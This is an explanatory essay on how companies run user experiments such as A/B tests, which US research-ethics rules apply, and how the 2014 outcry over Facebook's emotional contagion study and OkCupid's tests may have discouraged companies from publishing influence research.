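# How public controversy over user experiments affects what companies publish about influencing people

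## What user experiments are and which rules apply to them

In a user experiment, a company changes what some of its users see or receive and measures how they respond. Search engines, social networks, online shops and AI companies do this constantly, mostly to settle small design questions and usually without telling the people involved. Some of these experiments are also influence research, which studies how a product changes what people feel, believe or do. Companies have published a few of these studies, and some caused outrage, above all Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion, which altered the mix of positive and negative posts in people's feeds. Several researchers then warned that companies would keep experimenting but stop telling the public.

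The warning seems plausible. User experiments are cheap and very common, so a company can run one without outside help. The main US rules on human research also seldom apply to them, partly because of what the company plans to do with the results.

### How an A/B test works

Most user experiments are A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns people to version A or version B and compares the results. Suppose 20% of a photo-sharing app's users write in its comment box on any given day, and a designer thinks a larger box would get more users to comment. The company picks two million users, and its software gives each an equal chance of being assigned either box. About a million keep the old box and serve as the control group, and the rest get the larger one. The outcome measure, chosen beforehand, is the number of people who comment that day. The company counts 200,000 in the control group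 and 202,000 in the other group.

Since a coin flip alone determined who got which box, the two groups should be alike in age, mood, nationality and everything else, apart from chance differences. So either the box or luck produced the extra 2,000 commenters, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck tends to produce. If the box had no effect, two groups of a million would still typically differ by about 570 commenters. A gap of 2,000 is three and a half times that, and chance alone produces one so large less than once in two thousand tests. With 1,000 people in each group, the same effect would come out as 202 commenters against 200, while luck typically shifts the gap by about 18, so nobody could tell that the larger box worked.

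*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) gives n = 16σ²/θ² as a rule of thumb for how many people a test needs. Here n is the number of people in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a yes-or-no outcome at 20%) and θ is the size of the effect. An effect of two percentage points needs 6,400 people per group. The app's effect, a fifth of one percentage point, is ten times smaller and needs 640,000, a hundred times as many, because θ is squared. Simulations of newsletter tests in *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) give results close to the rule's, with 300 to 400 users per group needed to detect a change that multiplies the odds of the measured response by 1.5, and 750 to 800 for a change that multiplies them by 1.3.

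A tiny average effect can still matter. On a service with a billion daily users, a rise of a fifth of a percentage point in the share who comment means two million more people commenting every day. An average also doesn't show how an effect is spread across people. If the outcome were mood, the same small average could mean that everyone felt imperceptibly worse or that a few people felt much worse.

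AI products are tested in the same way. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments on a coding assistant. GitHub randomly selected a small fraction of eligible users of a popular code editor and split them into equal groups. The control group kept the existing model, and the others got the candidate. The team specified its target metrics before each experiment and ran most tests for at least a week so that lower weekend use would not distort the result.

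### How many experiments companies run

In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018), edited by Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, the bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer collected the most often repeated figures on how many experiments companies run. By 2016 Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year. A user of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was in about fifteen of some 200 concurrent experiments on any given day, and a Facebook user was in about ten Facebook experiments. The Bing figures come from *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013), and the Facebook figure comes from a 2015 episode of the podcast Radiolab.

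Newer counts are higher. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) concluded that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. The paper drew on a workshop of 26 experts, many of them from the platforms. It cites about 100,000 a year for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The Meta figure is less certain as an annual rate, because the title of the company post it comes from gives the number without a time period. A typical test lasts between three days and three months.

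The number of experiments a company reports can include tests that ordinary users never see. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports more than 700,000 experiments on its search engine in 2023. In most of them, outside raters scored the quality of results. Only 16,871 were live experiments on real searchers, or about 46 a day for one product. Google usually starts a live experiment on 0.1% of people and compares them with a control group.

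### Whom the Common Rule binds

User experiments use the same method as randomised medical trials, and the United States has regulated trials on people since the 1970s. Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016) trace this history in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry*. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required committee review of federally funded research on people and created a national commission to work out the ethics. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The regulations that put these principles into practice are called the Common Rule because many federal departments share the same text.

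The federal health department, HHS, sets out the current wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that spends its own money testing its own product on its own users is normally outside it. (Companies testing drugs or medical devices face similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration.)

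Universities take federal grants, and Meyer reports that virtually every academic and nonprofit research institute in the US requires review of all its human-subjects research as a matter of its own policy, whoever pays. An experiment that no federal rule would cover if a company ran it alone can therefore need a committee's approval once a professor joins the team. But under HHS guidance, researchers who only analyse data are not doing human-subjects research if they have not dealt with the people themselves and cannot readily identify them.

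Researchers who are not bound by the rule may not follow its practices either. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, had a language model read the papers of two large AI conferences from 2021 to 2023. Of the papers that collected new data from people, about 26% reported independent ethical review and about 18% reported consent. Some teams may have obtained both without reporting them, but psychology journals expect authors to report them.

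### What a review board checks, and when it can waive consent

The Common Rule requires a committee called an institutional review board, or IRB. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it. The board can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or stop it later.

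Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks that the choice of subjects is fair, with extra safeguards for children and others vulnerable to pressure, and that the plan protects privacy. Under the HHS text, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This matters a good deal for influence research, because a board reviewing a study of what keeps teenagers scrolling would weigh the risk to the teenagers in the study, but not the effects on everyone else if the company later used the findings.

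The board also looks at informed consent, which means that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves and that they may refuse. Researchers must ordinarily explain the study's purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks, and tell people that it is research and that they can stop at any time without penalty.

An IRB can waive all this if it finds and documents that:

- the study carries no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
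- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it without identifiable data, if they use such data;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects will get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Meyer argues that much company research would qualify, because a user who is in fifteen tests at once cannot read fifteen consent forms, and telling people in advance what a behavioural test is about will often spoil it. That seems right for the comment box, but it is less obvious for a test meant to shift people's mood or beliefs, where the size of the risk is itself in dispute. Under the last condition, a company also has less excuse than it might hope for never telling users, since a message sent a month later cannot ruin the experiment.

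### Research and quality improvement

Even where the Common Rule applies, it covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This roughly means knowledge that holds beyond the organisation that gathered it. The rule doesn't require review or consent for testing meant only to improve an organisation's own service, which counts as quality improvement.

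The official examples come from medicine. If a group of hospitals adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks patients' charts to see whether errors fell, HHS does not regard that as research. If a hospital introduces an untested treatment, partly to improve care and partly to gather scientific evidence on whether the treatment works, the project may be both quality improvement and research. This guidance is not binding and predates the 2018 revision, though HHS says it still reflects the department's thinking.

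Two companies could run the comment box test with the same code, number of users and outcome measure, but for different reasons. At one, a product manager wants to know whether to launch the larger box. At the other, a staff psychologist and a university colleague want to know whether visible invitations to speak make people more sociable in general. The first test is quality improvement and the second is research. The users' experience and any risk to them are the same in both, but the university colleague will probably need an IRB's approval before the test begins, while the product manager needs no permission from outside the company.

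That is an odd place to draw the line if the aim is to protect the people in the experiment. Meyer explains that in pure research the subjects bear the risk while the benefit goes mostly to society, whereas users may themselves gain from a better product. This reason is weaker when "better" means better for the company. Meyer gives the example of a casino chain that tested whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of the money put into them instead of 5%. They did not, and the chain changed all its machines.

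Publishing a test's results does not by itself make the test research, according to Meyer and the HHS guidance. People publish accounts of quality improvement because others may find them useful, and a project can count as research even if nobody plans to publish it. But a paper does provide evidence of a test's purpose. The emotional contagion paper placed its results in an academic debate about how moods spread, which suggested to Meyer that the experiment had a research aim as well as the practical one of understanding Facebook's feed. If the company had written up the results differently, or kept them to itself, the same experiment could easily have passed as quality improvement. That possibility leads to the later argument that the rules reward companies for not publishing.

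Companies publish anyway, partly because many of the data scientists they want to hire come from universities, may hope to return, and prefer an employer that lets them publish. Publishing also earns a company some standing among researchers. Companies can also study questions that are hard to answer elsewhere. A large platform can look in an afternoon for an effect that takes 640,000 people per group to detect, a sample beyond the reach of almost any university laboratory.

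## 2010 to summer 2014: the published experiments and the public reaction

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tested whether a message could get people to vote. The subjects were all users aged 18 or over in the United States who opened the site that day, about 61 million people. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) reported the results in *Nature* as "A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization". Most of the team worked at the University of California, San Diego. Adam Kramer, one of the team members from Facebook, later led the emotional contagion study.

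Facebook randomly assigned each user to one of three groups:

- 60,055,176 people saw a message at the top of their News Feed, the list of friends' posts on Facebook's opening page. It encouraged them to vote, linked to local polling places, and had an "I Voted" button with a count of the users who had clicked it. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked.
- 611,044 people saw the same message without the faces.
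- 613,096 people saw no message.

About 20% of the people who saw their friends' faces with the message clicked the button, against 18% of those who saw the message alone. People could click without voting, and their friends could see the click, so the team also checked 6.3 million users against public voter records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The message without faces made no measurable difference to turnout. The 0.39-point estimate is rough, even with 61 million subjects, because so few of them saw no message. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 to about 0.7 points.

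The team also looked for effects on close friends, defined as the people a user interacted with most, about ten per person. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, for a total of 340,000 extra votes, or about 0.14% of the voting-age population. Most of that total comes from the effect between friends, which was not far outside the range that the team's simulations produced by chance.

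The paper notes on its opening page that George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, which made it clear that a Facebook message might decide a close election. Yet the study caused far less anger than there was in 2014, and some of the sharper criticism of it came only then. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argued that a company able to persuade people to vote could also persuade them to vote for a certain candidate. Micah Sifry, in a piece included in a list of commentary kept by the research institute Data & Society, called the voting tool "the Real Manipulation to Worry About".

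A second Facebook experiment from 2012 drew even less notice. Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, wanted to know how much seeing a link on Facebook makes people share it. Friends often share the same links anyway, because they have similar interests or email each other. So Facebook randomly withheld some links from people's feeds and compared how often people shared a link with and without seeing it there. The pool held some 250 million users, and Facebook did not ask for their consent, as Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) pointed out in *All the world's a laboratory?*

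### The emotional contagion study

Emotional contagion means catching a mood from other people. Psychologists had shown it in laboratories but disagreed about whether moods also spread through social networks. Some suspected the opposite, that friends' happy posts make people feel worse by comparison. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested this on Facebook and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. At the time of the experiment, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University and Jamie Guillory was a doctoral student there. Facebook also had a business interest in the answer. Kramer later wrote, in a post that Fortune (2014) quoted, that the company was concerned that friends' negativity might lead people to avoid the site.

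The experiment ran for one week, from 11 to 18 January 2012, on 689,003 randomly chosen people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a friend's post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. By this test, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time a person in these groups loaded the News Feed, every post of the relevant kind had a chance of between 10% and 90% of being omitted, determined by the person's user ID. An omitted post could still appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed on the friend's own page throughout. Facebook did not add anything to anyone's feed or affect private messages.

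Withholding posts also leaves a person with fewer posts to read, which might change what they write regardless of emotion. Each experimental group therefore had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts picked at random. For example, someone who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of all posts, so the matching control lost 4.68% of posts at random. Each of the four groups included about 155,000 people who posted at least once that week.

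The outcome was the share of positive and negative words in people's own status updates. The table gives the changes per 10,000 words written, compared with the control groups.

| What Facebook withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Some negative posts | 6 more | 7 fewer |

These effects are very small. The participants wrote a little under 200 words each that week, so a typical person would write about one fewer positive word every five weeks. The largest differences were about one-fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. Kramer and colleagues argued that such effects still matter on a site of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

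People also wrote less when their feeds contained less emotion. Those shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. The journalist Robinson Meyer (2014) noted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* that Facebook had learned from this at least one way to get its users to post more.

It is harder to say whether anyone's mood changed, because nobody asked the participants how they felt. The psychologist John Grohol objected that the word-counting software suits essays better than short posts. He said it would find both a positive and a negative word in "I am not happy", which any human reader would call negative. This is a real weakness, but it probably didn't create the result. The software misread posts in the control groups too, so its mistakes should mostly have obscured the difference between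 the groups.

A bigger problem is that people may change what they post without feeling any different. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week might hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that imitation alone could not explain all the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words, even though they had no extra positive posts to copy. But tact would also produce that pattern, and the effects on the opposite emotion were the weakest in the study. The experiment shows that the tone of a feed slightly changes the tone of what people write, and it is decent evidence, though not proof, that the feed changes their mood.

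### The objections and the replies

The paper appeared online on 2 June 2014, and the outcry came at the end of the month. Much of it concerned a sentence in which Kramer and colleagues wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which all users agree when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". The law professor James Grimmelmann answered that informed consent requires at least a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact with questions, and a way to opt out without penalty, none of which Facebook's users had received.

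Defenders of such studies replied that asking people beforehand annoys them and changes how they behave (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014, *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*). Grimmelmann responded that if this were a good enough reason, researchers would never need consent for anything. As a compromise, Hancock proposed that companies tell people after an experiment and give them someone to contact. The anthropologist Mary Gray suggested that Facebook could also have emailed the participants links to the happy and sad moments they had missed. It's hard to see a scientific reason not to do something like this. The researchers might also have been better off arguing openly that the study qualified for a waiver of consent than claiming that people had agreed by signing up, because the waiver argument would have been easier to defend.

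Forbes then reported that Facebook's policy during the experiment had not mentioned research. According to *In re: Facebook*, a case page by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the September 2011 policy did not mention testing or analysis either. Facebook added all three terms in May 2012, four months after the experiment. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports that the company called it "complete fiction" to suggest that it had done research without permission, and argued that companies use customers' information to improve their services whether or not their policies mention research. Vincent also reported that the change followed an audit by the Irish data protection authority, so it was not necessarily an attempt to cover the experiment retroactively.

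Facebook's answer may be an adequate defence of product testing, but it doesn't support the paper's claim of informed consent, since people can't have consented to research by accepting a document that never mentioned it. On 3 July EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that Facebook had deceived its users. The Irish and British data protection authorities also said they would look into the matter.

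Cornell's part confused even the people involved. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, first told The Atlantic that the authors' university review board had approved the study. Cornell then said its board had not reviewed it. The board had concluded that no review was necessary, because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had access only to the results. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post by Grimmelmann, compares these statements with the paper's note on who did what. The note credits all three authors with designing the research, while Cornell described Hancock's and Guillory's early role as "initial discussions".

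The bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that the federal rules did not require Cornell to review the study, according to VentureBeat. If Cornell's account is accurate, her conclusion follows from the HHS guidance on researchers who only analyse data. It is less certain if the Cornell researchers helped to design the experiment before it ran, and experts whom Relias Media consulted for a special report saw a grey area. Cornell first named the US Army Research Office as a funder, then corrected its announcement to say that the study had no outside funding. Federal funding could have brought the work under the Common Rule.

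Other critics worried about vulnerable people. Lauren Weinstein, a privacy activist, wondered on Twitter whether Facebook had killed anyone. In comments under Kramer's public apology, users described their own depression and said they were alarmed that Facebook would experiment on what they saw. Hutton and Henderson (2017) note in *Beyond the EULA* that Facebook had no way to exclude people at risk or measure harm to individuals, and that children may have been among the subjects.

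*In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, replied that the ordinary risks of using Facebook dwarfed any new risk from the experiment. Because the effects were small, Yarkoni was very likely right about the average user, but the study could not have detected whether a few people had a much worse week. Participants also had no chance to decline, so somebody else decided that they would take the risk, however small.

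PNAS responded with an "Editorial Expression of Concern", a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, so the editors had judged it appropriate to publish. He added that it was still "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. A writer for the anthropology blog CASTAC (2014) called the statement murky. It is, but the rules left Verma in an awkward position. PNAS required authors to state that all participants had given informed consent, and it had accepted a data use policy as proof. The British Psychological Society called the study "socially irresponsible".

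Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and said that the benefits of the research might not have justified it. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made a narrower apology, saying that companies do ongoing research to test products and that this piece of it "was poorly communicated". The Hedgehog Review (2015) quotes her remark from The Wall Street Journal.

### OkCupid's answer

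On 28 July 2014, while people were still arguing about Facebook's experiment, the dating site OkCupid published *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a blog post by its co-founder Christian Rudder. Rudder (2014) noted that people disliked the Facebook experiment and wrote that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. The post then described three of OkCupid's own experiments.

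In January 2013, OkCupid removed all photos from its site for seven hours to promote a blind-date app. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photos, and those conversations "melted away". In another test, OkCupid showed a small sample of users some profiles with the text hidden. Judging by the ratings, the text made up less than 10% of what people thought of one another.

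The OkCupid experiment that upset people involved the match percentage, the site's estimate of how well two users suit each other. OkCupid told pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%. These pairs sent each other more first messages and were also more likely to go on to exchange four messages, OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation. The site also told good matches that they were bad ones. The best results came when two people were a good match and had been told so, but the false high score alone produced much of the effect. OkCupid notified the users of their correct scores after the experiment.

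As with the emotional words, the measure did not fully support the conclusion. Rudder took the messages as a sign that people liked each other. A reader named Jennifer objected in the comments that the messages might only show people giving a match a chance because they trusted the site. She recalled long, dull dates with partners scored above 90%.

OkCupid's match-score test looks worse on paper than Facebook's experiment, because OkCupid gave people false information about what they had come to the site to learn, while Facebook left posts out of a feed it was already filtering. One commenter who had run psychology experiments accepted the photo and text tests as A/B testing but wrote of the match scores, "You're just lying to people." The critic Robert Howell, whom Puschmann and Bozdag cite, argued that if OkCupid believed its own scores, it had knowingly sent people towards partners it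 thought were bad for them.

Some people were angry. Dalton (2014), in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, wrote that many users felt like lab rats and that the company was "utterly unapologetic". But the reaction was more mixed than the reaction to Facebook had been. Many of the post's commenters were amused or curious, and some asked for more statistics. On the day the post appeared, the blogger Tim Carmody asked why OkCupid's experiments didn't bother people the way Facebook's had. OkCupid had at least told the affected users afterwards. It also had no university partner or journal, so there was no review board to question and no editor to express concern. Rudder reacted to another company's scandal by disclosing more, which suggests that outrage does not always make companies go quiet.

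### Why this study and not the earlier ones

Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) provide the fullest evidence on what angered people. In *Unexpected expectations*, they analysed 2,790 reader comments on 20 news articles about the emotional contagion study and sorted the reactions into four themes.

Some commenters had not known that Facebook ran experiments. They would have objected to any experiment, and they compared themselves to lab rats. One wrote, "This was two years ago? Who knows what they're doing now".

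Others were anxious about manipulation. Many of them seem not to have realised that Facebook chose which posts to show, and they were as upset about the ordinary News Feed as about the week-long experiment. They worried about missing a friend's call for help, and some imagined Facebook swinging elections or driving people to suicide. Researchers use "manipulate" to mean changing something on purpose to see what happens, but headline writers and commenters used the word in its everyday sense.

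A third set of commenters was hostile to Facebook but not surprised. Many of them didn't use the site, and they thought its users should have known better. The last set thought the study was no big deal, because companies test things all the time and every medium tries to influence its audience.

Hallinan and colleagues conclude that different things bothered people because they disagreed about what Facebook was. Very few commenters weighed any benefit of the research, even though the Facebook study's researchers had been investigating whether Facebook makes people unhappy. The sample is limited to people who chose to comment on British and American news sites, and the paper doesn't say how common each theme was. A Guardian reader poll from the time, in which 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% said they were considering closing their accounts, was also limited to people who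 chose to respond.

The technology scholar danah boyd had reached a similar view within days. In *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (2014), a post on the Social Media Collective's blog, boyd asked why this study had provoked outrage when the voting study had not. People usually answered that emotional well-being is sacred, or that research differs from marketing. Neither answer satisfied boyd, who pointed out that news sites make readers anxious by promoting frightening stories to attract clicks, and hardly anyone calls that an unethical experiment. In boyd's view, people were really angry about the power of companies that collect data on them and decide what they see. This harm is hard to discuss in the abstract, and the study gave people something concrete to be angry about. The later essay *Untangling research and practice* makes the same case against researchers who had concentrated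 on review boards and consent forms, and calls for the same ethical approach to companies' everyday practices and their research.

This explanation fits the comments well, especially those from people who had just discovered that the News Feed was filtered. It explains less well why the anger came in 2014 and not in 2012, when Facebook was already collecting data and filtering feeds. Edward Snowden's revelations about the extent of US government surveillance, which came in 2013, between the two papers, may be part of the reason. One of the first tweets that Robinson Meyer quoted called the emotion experiment "terrifying" after "the Snowden stuff".

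The earlier test with shared links had a far larger pool of users than the emotional contagion study and also withheld friends' posts without asking anyone, so neither secrecy nor scale was enough to cause a scandal. The effect claimed in the voting study was much more consequential, but its message was displayed openly, and most people approve of voting. The emotional contagion study combined a hidden change with a subject that people feel strongly about, and half of it hid friends' good news.

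"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" also described its experiment in alarming terms. The abstract and the summary for general readers both mention people experiencing emotions "without their awareness". To a psychologist, this means only that moods spread unconsciously. To others, it sounded like Grimmelmann's paraphrase of the research goal, "We wanted to see if we could make you feel bad without ..."

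One lesson a company could take from this is to stop running hidden tests on people's emotions, or to tell people afterwards, as OkCupid did. Another is that the experiment caused the company no trouble for more than two years, until its researchers published a paper about it.

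## July 2014 to 2016: the warning about secrecy and Facebook's internal review

On 17 July 2014, about three weeks after the outcry began, *Nature* printed a column headlined "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground". The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and five co-authors wrote it on behalf of 27 other ethicists, according to *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014), a Carnegie Mellon University press release about one of the co-authors, the philosopher Alex John London. They thought critics had misjudged the emotional contagion study. Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook's Controversial Mood Study* quotes their warning that the "extreme response" could lead to such research "being done in secret or not at all".

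Meyer and her co-authors defended the experiment partly by arguing that Facebook changes its feed all the time and that nobody knew in advance that this change would make anyone worse off. Some academic studies had suggested that friends' happy posts make people unhappy, and if so, the users who saw fewer happy posts would have benefited. The results pointed the other way, but they did not show whether people's moods had changed, which would be a public health concern, or only what they felt free to post. Meyer and her co-authors wanted Facebook and academics to run more studies to find out. They also argued that critics who think it wrong to alter the emotional tone of what people see should object when companies, non-profits and governments do it every day. People who accept the everyday practice, they said, should want somebody to measure its risks and publish the results.

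The column conceded that the researchers should have sought an ethical review and told the participants afterwards. London thought asking for consent would also have been better, but not necessary, because Facebook had stayed within what users could reasonably expect. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that many news readers had not known Facebook filtered their feeds at all.

Yarkoni had made a similar forecast on his blog two weeks earlier. Facebook was one of the few companies that occasionally published such results, he wrote, and "that will probably change as a result of this controversy". He thought the researchers were open to charges of research misconduct only because they had tried to publish in a scientific journal. But he also saw a benefit in the controversy. He had assumed that most people knew companies experimented on them, and the reaction convinced him that a surprising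 number did not. He proposed a single set of rules for consumer data that would apply whether or not a company's work counted as research, so a company could not avoid them by keeping its results to itself. Companies would have to explain how they use people's data, offer a way to opt out where possible, and let users see how their data had been used in the past. In exchange, academics could freely study the data once the company had removed identifying details.

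The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, in *Ain't Just the Meat It Is Also the Motion*, replied that the column did not address the main criticism. Facebook's researchers had argued that users consented by accepting a policy, which Caplan found three clicks away from Facebook's main page. They had never argued that consent was unnecessary. Caplan accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether the study could have gone ahead without it. But he found it extraordinary to suggest that trying to worsen the moods of hundreds of thousands of people, probably including many minors, required neither explicit consent nor oversight. The warning did not persuade him either. He wrote that when scientists won't condemn a breach of the rules for fear of a "chilling effect on valuable research", they show how necessary the rules are.

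The two sides disagreed partly about risk. Medical researchers have traditionally been allowed to assign patients to treatments at random only if experts as a group don't know which treatment is better, as Meyer explains in her chapter of the handbook by Selinger and colleagues. Facebook's study arguably met that standard, since psychologists disagreed about whether happy posts cheer people up or bring them down. Either way, though, one of the two groups would probably have a slightly worse week. Patients in a medical trial have usually agreed to face that kind of uncertainty, but Facebook's users had not.

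Both sides could be right about secrecy, because fair criticism can still lead companies to keep quiet about their experiments. Meyer and her co-authors were predicting what companies would do, while Caplan was talking about what researchers owe their subjects.

### Why withholding results can pay

The warning rests on an argument about incentives. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a company is considering an experiment on its users' moods, and what it would learn is worth 10 to the company. Publishing the results would add 2 by helping with hiring and reputation, but it would carry a 5% risk of a backlash in which the company would lose 100. Keeping the results secret would carry a 1% risk that someone exposes the experiment. The company would then lose 200, because people would be angry about both the experiment and the concealment.

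| Option | Gain | Expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment and publish | 12 | 5% of 100 = 5 | 7 |
| Experiment and withhold the results | 10 | 1% of 200 = 2 | 8 |
| Don't experiment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding is slightly better than publishing. Before June 2014 the same company might have put the risk of a backlash at 1%, which would have made publishing worth 11. The outcry only has to raise that estimate above 4% to make withholding the better choice, even if nobody at the company has anything to hide.

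A small change in the risk of exposure can reverse the result. Publishing is worth 7 whatever that risk is. Withholding is also worth 7 when the risk is 1.5%, and less when it is higher. Above 5%, withholding is worth less than nothing, so the company would do better to drop the experiment than to run it in secret. Publishing would be better still, unless the risk of a backlash against it passed 12%. The argument for secrecy therefore fails if journalists, former employees or courts often expose hidden experiments.

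The numbers also vary by experiment. A paper about a larger comment box would outrage hardly anyone, so publishing that test would be worth almost the full 12. Companies have the strongest incentive to withhold influence research, especially on sensitive subjects such as mood and voting. If the warning is right, they might publish as many papers as before but leave out the studies that people would most want to know about, and a count of papers would not reveal this.

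The example treats the company as a single decision-maker, but researchers have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. Jeffrey Hancock, the Cornell professor who worked on the emotional contagion study, needed police protection after the outcry, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today*. A scientist who has seen that happen to a colleague may not want to sign the next paper, even if publishing it would benefit the company. The example also sets the value of not experimenting at zero, which is the company's point of view. Meyer's chapter treats a company's failure to study its customers as an ethical issue. A company that runs no experiments will still change its product, and it may never find out whom the changes hurt.

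A backlash can also lead a company to ask users for permission. Meyer's chapter gives an example that involved data collection rather than an experiment. In December 2016, the note-taking service Evernote announced that a few employees would be able to read users' notes, with names removed, to check how well its machine learning worked. Users could opt out, but many objected, and Evernote quickly changed the policy so that employees could read notes only if users opted in. However, users could object only because Evernote had told them about the plan, and another company might have concluded that it should keep such plans secret.

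### The news experiment and the missing video

An apparent example of the secrecy that Meyer and her co-authors feared came to light days before the congressional elections of November 2014, when the journalist Micah Sifry reported in Mother Jones on a Facebook experiment. Before the 2012 presidential election, Solomon Messing, a data scientist at the company, had altered the feeds of 1.9 million randomly chosen users. If a friend had shared a news story, Facebook moved it towards the top of the feed, where people would normally see something more personal, such as a wedding announcement or baby pictures. Facebook did not tell these users about the change.

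Sifry learned of the experiment from two public talks by Lada Adamic, another Facebook data scientist. In 2013, Adamic showed a chart at News Foo, an annual conference that drew hundreds of journalists and technologists. Self-reported turnout on the chart was 64% without the change and more than 67% with it. A video of the talk was on YouTube, but Facebook took it down after Sifry asked the company about Messing's work.

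Facebook said it was only protecting the findings so that Messing could publish an academic paper. Its spokesman, Michael Buckley, called the experiment an "in product" test. Facebook had used a list of 100 leading media outlets to look at whether more news from friends would change how often people commented, liked and shared, and whether they voted. Buckley said academic reports due in 2015 would fully describe what the company had done in 2012.

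The explanation is possible but a little odd, because Messing had already included the findings in a Stanford dissertation, *Friends that matter* (Messing, 2013). Its public abstract describes a large 72-day field experiment that increased voter turnout. Messing's website also has a fuller account, *Social News and Civic Engagement*. It is undated but cites work from 2014, so it must be later than the dissertation.

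According to this account, Facebook slightly boosted news links in the feeds of 1.12 million American users from 26 August 2012 and left another 560,000 users' feeds unchanged. Messing excluded another group, whose news links Facebook had moved down, which may explain why Sifry's total is higher. The boosted links included sports and entertainment stories as well as politics. People in the boosted group saw about 40% more stories on public affairs in the top three places of their feeds.

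After the election, Facebook invited three-quarters of the adults in both groups to take a survey, and about 12,300 people, or 1% of those invited, responded. In the boosted group, 70.9% said they had voted, compared with 68.9% in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in forty such experiments. Adamic's larger figures may describe only occasional Facebook users, among whom the effect was strongest.

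The experiment may also have affected people's political views. Independents in the boosted group gave slightly more liberal answers on policy, perhaps because more of the news they saw came from liberal friends than from conservative ones. Their feelings about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney showed no clear difference. Messing calls the evidence "highly preliminary" and says the true effects may be much smaller. This caution is justified because the 1% who answered were more politically engaged than other users, and nobody checked their answers against voting records, as Bond and colleagues had done for the 2010 experiment.

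The paper that Facebook said it was protecting does not seem to have appeared in a journal. A separate experiment with the voting button on election day in 2012 did not appear in one until 2017, when Jones, Bond and colleagues reported it in their paper *Social influence and political mobilization*, with the approval of a university review board.

This case partly fits the warning. In 2013 a Facebook employee described an experiment on voters to an audience full of journalists, and after the outcry of 2014 the company withdrew the recording of the talk when a journalist asked about it. But Facebook had been secretive about its election research well before the outcry. Sifry and colleagues at the news site TechPresident had been asking about the 2012 voting button for two years, and Facebook had either not answered or vaguely promised an eventual academic paper.

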